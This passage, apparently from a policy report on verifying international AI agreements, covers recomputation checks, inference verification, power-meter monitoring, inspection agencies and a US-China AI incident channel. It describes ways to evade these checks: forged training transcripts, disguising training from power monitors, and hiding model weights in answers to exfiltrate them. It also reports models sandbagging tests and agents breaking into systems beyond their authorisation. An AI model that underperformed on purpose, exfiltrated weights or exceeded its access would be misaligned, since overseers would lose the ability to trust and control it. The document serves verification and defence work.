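Both versions need a neutral data centre, which the rival parties build and secure together to run checks on secret data. Harack and colleagues would put it in a third country, with guards and inspectors from both sides and a rule that nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. It could be cut off from all networks, with couriers bringing the encrypted data and the keys separately. Each side might reserve the right to wipe the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. Several such centres in different countries could check one another's results.

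Construction could begin now, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. Harack and colleagues note that no civilian AI data centre is thought to be safe from a serious attack by a capable state. This one would hold the secrets of two great powers and have staff from both inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Without it, the Verifier could still use the commitments to check whether the Prover had altered its records, but the Prover would have to let the Verifier see those records.

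Even verdicts can leak information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so a Verifier that could ask anything might gradually reconstruct a secret. Both sides would therefore have to approve the test programs and limit the number of answers released. The Prover would also need some assurance that the Verifier's secret questions test only for compliance. Harack and colleagues suggest that the Prover could run its own checks on the hidden questions without reading them.

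### Recomputing random pieces of a training run

In the off-chip version, the recorded traffic shows what went into a group of chips and what came out, but someone still has to confirm that the declared calculation produces those outputs from those inputs. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit proposes repeating small parts of it.

The Prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Built-in software on each chip saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory at random times and records a hash of it. The Verifier later picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, a trusted cluster loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and checks whether the result matches the later one. The transcript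 must also account for the snapshots that inspectors find on the chips.

If a fraction *f* of the segments between checkpoints break the rules and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than *k*. Rarer violations need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to recorded traffic and calculate that if one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false records.

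The computing and storage needed for checks depend on how finely the Prover divides the run. If a run of 10^26 operations (2.9 million chip-days on H100s) is divided into 100,000 segments, checking 300 of them means repeating 0.3% of the work, which would take 1,000 chips in the neutral data centre about nine days. With 10,000 segments, the same number of checks would take nearly three months. But every segment needs a checkpoint, and a checkpoint can take up terabytes. At one terabyte each, 100,000 checkpoints would fill 100 petabytes. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

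The 95% figure rests on several assumptions:

- *The Prover cannot predict the selection.* Otherwise it could keep the violations out of the segments that the Verifier will check.
- *The transcript covers everything the chips did.* Work at an undeclared site would not appear in it at all.
- *The violation affects many segments.* Someone can plant a hidden behaviour in a model with only a few training examples. If these all fall in one segment out of 100,000, then 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding them.
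- *The check recognises every bad segment.* If it recognises only half, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%.
- *Good segments always pass.* If 1% of them fail by accident, an honest Prover also has a 95% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large forbidden training run than a small act of sabotage. Catching large runs is also more useful for the treaties that governments are most likely to want.

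The Prover might also forge a transcript that ends in the right weights but misreports how they were trained. Shavit suggests requiring the Prover to start from random weights generated by an agreed formula, and to commit to its training data before it begins. The Verifier could also keep some of its tests for forgery secret. But researchers had already fooled earlier methods of this kind, and Shavit left the design of a provably secure one as an open problem. Committing to the data in advance is also hard in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

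Inspectors would have to visit some chips to confirm that the snapshots are genuine. Shavit calculated that for an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 1.3 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. For a run of 10^25 operations, the number rises to 771. These figures assume that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that the inspectors have a full list of chips.

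### Why honest computers disagree

The last assumption in the list fails on ordinary hardware. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, the largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the chip first adds 1 to −65,504, it rounds the result back to −65,504 because the format cannot store −65,503, and the final answer is 0.

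Different chips add in different orders and round in different ways. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-term sum that comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip, the L40S, and 0.0020 on another, the A100. Such differences accumulate over a long training run, so two honest runs end with different weights. If the Verifier accepted results that were merely close, a cheater could hide small changes within the tolerance.

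Researchers have made clear progress on exact recomputation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results and shares its rounding decisions with the auditor. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models, the largest with 117 million parameters. The drawback is that the trainer has to store a great many rounding decisions.

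Badash and colleagues avoid burdening the trainer. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips multiply matrices, the main operation in AI, and wrote a program that imitates the chips on an ordinary processor. The program exactly reproduced every result in their tests, including products of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The auditor only needs to know which chip did the original work. An ordinary processor is much slower than an AI chip, but this matters less if the auditor repeats only a sample of the work.

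In the largest demonstration, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a complete language model with 1.61 billion parameters, using software that adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Anyone can repeat any training step on a single Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same result to the last bit. Repeating the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so Gensyn, the company behind the model, wants many volunteers to check individual steps.

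Gensyn published the data, code and checkpoints for OPEN-1B, so the project doesn't show that a training run can be recomputed while its details stay secret. The software's fixed order of operations also slows training somewhat. A frontier developer would have to adopt such software for a much larger run, and an agreement would probably have to require it, since few companies would slow down their training voluntarily.

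### Checking models in use

An agreement may also require checks on inference, for example to confirm that a company is running the model it declared. The same rounding problem arises here. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

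The method makes inference more predictable. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the provider uses a random seed that the verifier also knows. The verifier runs the same model over the finished answer, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, and compares each token with its own prediction. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's choice was from its own and averages this distance over many tokens.

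The method needed no more than 300 tokens to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to cut costs. It required no extra work from the provider. But Karvonen and colleagues tested models of only about 8 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, the standard score could not reliably detect the smallest changes when honest providers used different types of chip. Combining the scores in other ways helped, as did using the same hardware on both sides.

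Another option is to remove the rounding differences during inference. Most of them don't change the output, because the most likely token is usually far ahead of the next. *MarginGate* (2026) repeats a step more precisely only when two tokens are nearly tied. This made the outputs fully repeatable while rechecking about 19% of steps on a model with 8 billion parameters and 15% on one with 14 billion. The method works only when the model always picks the most likely token, and many services don't run models that way.

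Exact inference also matters for security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who controls a server and hides a model's weights in ordinary answers by slightly changing the choice of words. A state that trained a forbidden model in a monitored data centre could smuggle it out the same way. Checking the answers against a shared seed reduces the amount of data that can be hidden more than 200-fold, to about 0.1 bits per token.

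That is still too much for a large site. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. It could leak 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the cheat controls every answer and the cluster runs constantly. They regard this channel as by far the largest leak that would remain, and fully repeatable inference would nearly close it.

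Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle make the neutral data centre unnecessary. They are mathematical proofs that a calculation followed certain rules, and they reveal nothing else about it. The obstacle is the amount of computation they require. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 986 seconds of preparation and then 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 to prove.

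### Power meters as a cross-check

Electricity use offers independent evidence of what chips are doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A program learned the patterns in this current and raised an alarm when it detected any others. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the test used a model with only 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector.

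The method depends on a clean recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recording, the monitor stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor on work they know is forbidden, though this test does not catch every corrupted recording.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that took two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs over a day. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result.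 If a real data centre behaves like the simulated one, a state would need much more compute to gain a modest chance of avoiding detection.

Power meters complement recomputation but cannot replace it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work took place. A Prover could declare a large permitted job, skip it and spend the electricity on something else. Recomputation would expose the false declaration, while the meter would help catch work that the Prover had not declared at all.

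Power readings can also leak secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that measuring a chip's power 1,000 times a second can expose its data even under confidential computing, but that combined readings for many chips do not carry the same risk. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second. A Prover would probably either insist that such readings stay inside a sealed device that reported only alarms, or accept only the slower meter for the whole building.

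### When a model hides what it can do

Even if the neutral data centre holds the right model and an accurate record of its training, the tests may still give the wrong result if the model underperforms on purpose.

Testers in the neutral data centre would have more access to a model than outsiders who can only question it. They could train it further on a dangerous task before measuring its ability, which may reveal skills it does not show when simply asked. They could also search the training data for examples that teach it to fail. The commitments would let them confirm that the model under test is the one the Prover uses. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to prepare a model for them.

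None of these remedies can prove that an ability is absent. Harack and colleagues think methods for testing models must improve enormously before states can depend on them for high-stakes agreements. Rules about how much compute or which data a training run used avoid this problem because compliance does not depend on how the model behaves.

For cases that programs cannot settle, people could examine the material inside the neutral data centre and report only whether it complies. They might notice problems that no test had anticipated. But their memories cannot be wiped like a computer's, so the Prover would worry about what they might later reveal. Harack and colleagues suggest barring these assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for some years afterwards. For the most sensitive material, the researchers consider having assessors live and work in isolation for years.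 They think this would be unworkable in most cases, but that it might be kept in reserve for a dispute that could otherwise destroy an agreement.

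## What kind of international body could inspect and enforce?

Somebody has to carry out these checks and decide what happens when a state fails one. Accascina (2026) points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no multilateral organisation has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. Most proposals for an inspection and enforcement body start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

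### How nuclear inspections work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The state declares what it has, and inspectors check. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the main declaration, an itemised list of the material at a facility by type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA uses these lists to work out whether anything is missing:

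unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, it should end with 530 kg. If inspectors measure 526 kg, 4 kg are unaccounted for, which is half the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The gap may only be measurement error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error amounts to ten bombs' worth, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

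Accounting covers only the material a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states give more information and let inspectors look for undeclared material. By June 2025, 144 states allowed such inspections, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows heavily from nuclear practice.

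The board has 35 member governments. If it finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. This can take years. Inspectors reported undeclared nuclear work in Iran in 2003, the board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. An AI agency would have to work much faster, because even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a dangerous AI model would fall 27-fold in three years.

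### Which nuclear tools suit AI?

Krawec considers whether 24 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) tools could each have a counterpart for AI, and discusses three in detail. The study takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

Krawec rates a database of open-source information, like the IAEA's, as highly feasible for AI. The IAEA's software collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build a similar database on AI without any government's consent. Epoch AI's map of data centres already does part of this.

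Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the IAEA trade data that no agreement obliges them to share, and AI developers could publish summaries of their compute use or the results of safety tests. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, and a company that was cheating would leave out the project that broke the rules.

Itemised inventories get a low rating because no authority has the power to demand them. They otherwise suit AI well, because counting chips involves none of the measurement error that affects plutonium accounting. However, a complete count of chips would provide less assurance than a complete account of plutonium, since a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes.

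Tools that detect radiation have no AI counterpart. Nuclear inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium on a wall long after the work has stopped, but a deleted training run leaves no such residue. An AI agency would therefore depend more on the IAEA's practice of comparing a state's declarations with inspection findings and outside information, so that a false declaration has to be consistent with everything else the agency knows.

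### Lessons from chemical weapons, missiles and aviation

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, so the accused state cannot block it alone. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, even though investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining. A government that asks for an inspection has to make an open accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI agency would therefore need routine inspections that don't require an accusation. Having no inspections is worse. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* recounts how the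 Soviet Union ran a secret programme under it until defectors exposed it.

Under the American-Soviet missile treaties, the two sides inspected each other, without an international agency. This suited two rivals who would not have trusted a third party with their secrets. But inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, while its ban on missiles had no end date. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, inspectors no longer had the right to check, and there was no judge to settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019. An AI agreement should keep inspection rights in force for as long as its limits apply.

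In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments instead of airlines. It checks whether a country has adequate safety laws and a competent regulator. These audits are cheap and expose few company secrets, but they can miss a regulator that relies too much on the companies it oversees. The American regulator left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An audit of AI regulators would therefore have to check what they do as well as what their laws require.

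### An agency, a laboratory, a certifier or a club?

The proposal with the most political support is an inspection agency linked to the UN. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal for one in September 2026, and the Norwegian prime minister compared the proposed agency to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, help with verification and call governments together when AI reaches certain capabilities. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Germany, Canada and Australia among the countries whose leaders signed, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The capability thresholds and the agency's powers are still undecided. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres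 urged governments to put safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national regulators, supported by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Members would get access to the chips needed to train and run frontier models. That is a strong incentive to join for a country that imports its chips, but a weak one for the United States, where the leading designers are based, and for China if it can make enough of its own.

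A joint laboratory would follow the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states fund together and govern with one vote each. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a project to build AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Several governments would sponsor and oversee it, and the essay focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Members would no longer have to race each other, but China would probably see the project as a rival. The project would also be expensive, since a billion dollars, roughly the scale of CERN's yearly budget, would buy only 40,000 H100s at the price used earlier, or about 0.2% of the world's AI chips. Members would still need inspectors to find out what outsiders are building.

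In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack call for a new organisation to certify countries instead of companies. Under the full plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Trager returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, this time drawing mainly on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering.

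The Financial Action Task Force was created in 1989 by a short paragraph in a G7 declaration, without a treaty. It assesses each country's laws and regulators but does not send inspectors into banks. It puts countries that fail on grey or black lists, and banks elsewhere often stop doing business there. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Trager thinks an AI version could start within months. Its standards might require independent safety tests and close supervision of AI systems that develop their own successors. Members could refuse to supply chips, cloud computing or chipmaking equipment to countries that did not meet the standards.

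The Netherlands and South Korea would have real power in such a system because of their place in the chip supply chain. But using that power against the United States would mean giving up American models and chips, and probably facing retaliation. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join if their trading partners do. The body could also repeat ICAO's weakness, because checking whether a country's regulator enforces its AI laws takes much more work than reading the laws. Trager suggests getting data from cloud providers and developers to help check enforcement.

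The smallest proposals would start with a few leading states or companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a US-led forum that sets standards, analyses risks and makes the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier said China should be a member. AI executives discussed the idea with G7 leaders at Évian. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026) objects that companies are designing their own regulator. The objection has force because a forum that rewards compliance with access to American models would also help American companies sell them.

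A club could also form without the two leading powers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. This would work best on companies that want customers in those countries, but would have little effect on a secret military project.

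| Proposal | Members | Powers | Who decides | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-linked agency | UN members | Standards and help with verification | To be negotiated | Access to chips, in one version |
| Joint laboratory | Democracies, including the US | Building advanced AI together | Sponsoring governments | A share in the project |
| Certification body | States that adopt its standards | Assessing and listing countries | Members adopt standards jointly | Refusing trade in AI and chips |
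| US-led forum | Participating states, perhaps including China | Standards and risk analysis | US leadership | Access to the technology |
| MIRI's draft treaty | As many states as possible | Banning large training runs, monitoring chips, inspecting sites | The US and China, by consensus | Sanctions, then force |

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed and drastic of these proposals. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until scientists know how to build it safely. The halt might last decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

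MIRI's text bans any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Several existing models exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would examine the code and data. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a single small group of chips outside the system could not reach the limit quickly.

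The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission intended to build superintelligence, so prosecutors would not have to prove that intent. It also restricts research into better algorithms.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement. It adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. Both members must agree to any decision, and each can veto what the technical body does. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the compute limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Council members pay the regular budget on a scale they set themselves, so at first the two countries would pay for all of it.

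The voting rule in the MIRI draft creates a serious problem. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, inspectors could not visit unless the United States agreed. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the Council on the IAEA's board, but that board can find a state in breach by majority vote, as it did with Iran. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection proceeds unless a large majority objects. The draft partly makes up for its voting rule by having each power run its own verification programme, with access to everything the technical body knows. China might learn this way that the United States was cheating, but the Council still could not say so without American consent.

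### What happens after a violation?

Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then calls an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could arrive about six days after a complaint, soon enough to interrupt the 96-day hidden run described earlier, but they might still be too late to secure the model. Officials waiting for access may search people and vehicles leaving the site, but a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send a one-terabyte model elsewhere in under 15 minutes.

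Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If one hidden site lay among 200 equally suspicious buildings, 20 random visits would have a 10% chance of finding it. The agency would need good intelligence to improve those odds, which is partly why the draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Once the Council has found a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Cutting off chip supplies is milder but works slowly, since a state can keep using the chips it has. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a way to make chip controls more effective. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce only chips that run approved models. States would gradually retire the old chips, except perhaps in scientific centres under international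 control. A government that broke the agreement would then find it much harder to replace its training hardware. But governments would also have to account for the chips already in use.

A state may leave the treaty. North Korea withdrew from the NPT and then tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its weapons. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or putting important data centres in third countries. Both would give each state a way to cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated dispute.

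As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes on AI hardware when credible evidence shows that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not occupy territory permanently. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

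Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. All parties to the agreement would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on their own data centres. A state could also attack before the Council reviewed the case, and the United States or China could then veto any finding against itself. The threat of force is therefore most credible against weaker countries.

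### Secrets, powerful states and control of the agency

Inspectors might pass on what they see. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on UN inspection teams in Iraq. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Defenders of inspections reply that agencies have learned to limit leaks. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for disclosing secrets, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. But an AI inspector would need to examine the computers themselves, so an AI agency would depend much more on technical methods that check a computation without revealing it.

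MIRI's draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices from a training site. But the technical body it would create must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A French or Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to let inspectors from both governments examine its code. Other countries would have good reason to ask for a body that withholds some information from its most powerful members.

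Critics also expect powerful states to escape the rules. The five countries that the NPT exempts from safeguards also hold the five Security Council vetoes. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a polemic against slowing AI by international agreement, claims that nobody could verify Chinese compliance, so only the United States would slow down. That claim is overstated, although the searches described earlier could not rule out every hidden site. Supporters of a bilateral agreement would rely on reciprocity to deter cheating, whatever the agency decided.

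The Dossier further objects that an international committee would have wide discretion over a technology used for everything from medicine to office work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might control superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. That reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, people would live with the monitoring for all that time to prevent something nobody could yet build. The draft schedules a review conference every three years, open to every member, but only the Council can amend the text.

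## How can two governments warn each other about an AI incident?

Two governments can set up a warning line long before they agree on inspectors or limits, because it commits them to very little. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create one for AI incidents. Most experience with such lines comes from Washington and Moscow.

### What earlier warning lines did

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to nuclear war. It carried text instead of voice, which gave each side time to translate and consider each message. According to War on the Rocks (2026), American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculations. In June 1967, for example, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the war zone were going to help the USS *Liberty*,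 a US ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Soviet forces might have detected the aircraft but could not have known their purpose.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with US and Soviet warships that shadowed each other at close range. It set rules for manoeuvring, banned simulated attacks and had the two navies meet every year to go over complaints. Naval officers could settle most problems this way without involving their leaders.

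In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. The centres handle routine notices, such as missile launch notifications, so their staff use the link even when there is no emergency. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn President Vladimir Putin about the use of hacking to interfere in the American election. The vote was eight days away and stolen emails were already public, so the warning could at most deter further interference.

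Governments can easily abandon confidence-building measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a worse record. In 1999, a year after the two countries agreed on a direct telephone link between their presidents, American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A line is of little use if officials at the other end are angry or have no instructions about what to say, but a written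 warning that needs no reply would still arrive.

### From New York to Shenzhen

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the dialogue existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work.

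Two days earlier, CNN had reported a near miss between the two countries, which Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026) retells. During the American operation against Iran that spring, a US military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The commentary suggests that this episode led to the channel, but its evidence is that the episode came first, and neither government has connected the two.

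The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The table compares the wording of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) with that of the American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

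| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral channel for AI incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
| Contacts, deadlines, content of a notice | Not specified | Not specified |

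The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless for now because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Chinese text also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It does not connect this military arrangement with the AI channel, so officials would still have to decide which line to use if an AI system caused a military emergency.

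On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and that he expected the governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert.

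The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Besides the remarks about human control and "joint guardrails", Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported that officials would hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November and were preparing it through the mechanism they use for trade talks. The public record up to late November contains no opening date, named contacts or procedure for the channel.

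### Which events should trigger a notice?

VOA asked several specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. People close to the Chinese negotiators emphasised models that escape or get out of control, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster.

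The choice of trigger matters, as three events from 2026 show. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The third event was the false report about the Chinese ship. The table applies each trigger literally to all three.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Chinese ship |
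|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in the US or China | Yes | No | No |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not | No, the boarding never happened |
| Possible threat to national security | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Model escapes or gets out of control | Yes | Probably | No |

The ship case probably came closest to a clash between the two countries, yet only the vaguest trigger covers it. To report the incident, the United States would have had to admit that its forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. A channel for questions might have been more useful, since an American official could have asked about the cargo before the aircraft took off. But the question would have alerted a real smuggler, and China might have refused to answer.

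Deliberate attacks using AI, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes from accidents during AI research, raise a similar difficulty. No government will send a notice of its own secret attack, so the victim has to start the conversation. The channel therefore needs a form for queries as well as one for notices.

A low threshold could overwhelm the staff. According to the commentary in Huxiu, CLTR, a British research organisation, recorded 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July 2026. If each had led to a notice, the two governments would have exchanged about ten a day, compared with about three that month if only 1% of cases had passed the threshold. Stanford University's AI Index counted only 362 AI safety incidents in all of 2025, so the two organisations are probably counting different things. American and Chinese counts could differ just as widely if each government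 used its own definition of an incident.

According to the same commentary, the two sides have not settled who decides whether a threat is serious, and China objects to a definition that one side controls. The two governments could agree on a short list of events that always require a notice, such as an AI agent entering the other country's power grid or hospital networks, and let each government decide for itself about other events.

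Bessent's phrase about each country's models also needs interpretation. If someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, China may know nothing about it, because developers know much less about how people use a model once they have published its weights. It would be more practical to make the government with the best information responsible for giving the warning, wherever the model came from.

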